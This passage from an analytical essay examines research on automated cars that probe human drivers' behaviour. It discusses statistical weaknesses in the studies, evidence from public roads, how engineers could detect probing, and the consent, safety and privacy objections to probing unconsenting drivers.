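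This is some of the best evidence that a planner of this kind can work with real people over many encounters. It doesn't show that probing was the reason it worked, because neither of the simpler cars learned about the driver. A better comparison would have been a car that had the same model of adaptation but learned only passively. Holding people back is also a strange goal for an ordinary car.

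Both papers seem to have the same statistical problem as the 2016 study. The comparison between the two drones has 327 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent observations) from 11 people. The main driving tests in the 2025 paper have 599 from 20 people, just under the 600 encounters that each car had in each setting. The 2022 simulator tests avoid this problem, with nine degrees of freedom from ten drivers in each setting, and they show that people did adapt. The results are less certain to extend to other people than the reported p-values imply.

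The 2025 paper also warns that cars which repeatedly merge in front of human drivers may make those drivers more aggressive. That would be a serious drawback of probing, but the experiment measured progress, collisions and the car's reward, not aggression. To test this directly, researchers could have people drive among either probing or passive cars for several sessions, then observe how they treat an unfamiliar car that is neither.

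### Cars on public roads

Most research on how drivers respond to automated cars takes place in simulators, presumably because experiments on real roads are risky and complicated, as Scarì and colleagues suggest. They describe a study in which Brown and colleagues used publicly available videos to examine how other drivers reacted to a real automated car. Such videos show real encounters in detail, but researchers can't tell from them how common each reaction is or how a driver would have reacted if the car had moved differently.

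Scarì and colleagues also discuss 2017 work by Risto and colleagues on how vehicles communicate through movement. Road users treated slowing early, stopping short and creeping forward as deliberate signals, even at busy intersections. An automated car that inches forward at a four-way stop is therefore using a signal that people already understand.

Waymo made its taxis more assertive, but assertive movement is not necessarily active probing. A car may creep forward to see past a parked van, to claim its turn, or because its planner predicts that others will yield.

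The company that built a car can check whether it was probing. Its engineers will know if the planner includes a reward for information. For a planner that probes implicitly, they could replay the scene with the car's belief about the other driver set to near certainty. If the car still creeps forward in the same way, it probably wasn't creeping to gain information. If it moves off immediately or waits, the creeping was probably a probe.

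### Testing people who haven't agreed to it

The participants in these simulator studies agreed to take part, even when the researchers misled them about whom they would meet. A driver on a public road has not agreed to be probed, may not know that the other car is automated, and can't easily leave the encounter. Yet the benefits of probing go mostly to the automated car and its passengers.

Human drivers do this to each other all the time, without asking permission. Cooper and colleagues note that joining a busy highway requires sticking the car's nose out so that others will slow down. A car that never did this might never merge, which is a good defence of a nudge that is part of a merge. In the 2016 study's motorway probes, however, the car had no destination and braked in front of people to see whether they were paying attention. The comparison with human drivers is a poor defence of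 those probes, because a person who did the same would seem dangerous or hostile.

Probing can also protect the person being probed. In the same study, the car gave distracted drivers more room once it had identified them. A passive car would have taken longer to do this. But probing puts drivers at risk before it benefits them, and the risk is greatest for distracted drivers.

The comparison with human drivers is weaker because a company can install the same probing policy in every car it operates and record the results, whereas one impatient driver bothers only a few people a day. The records could also reveal more than how someone merges. Ji and colleagues tested whether their robot could distinguish autistic from non-autistic people by their responses, with diagnosis in mind. That may be useful in a clinic with consent, but few people would want a passing car to draw such conclusions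 about them.

Ji and colleagues suggest keeping only the proportions of each personality type in a crowd and discarding the estimates for individuals. A car needs an estimate of the other driver while it is merging, but it could delete that estimate as soon as the two cars part. This would protect privacy, but the car would have to start learning again if it met the same driver the next day. Deleting estimates would not address the objection to the physical risk. That would require limiting the movements themselves, for example by allowing a probe only when the same movement would be reasonable even if the car learned nothing from it.
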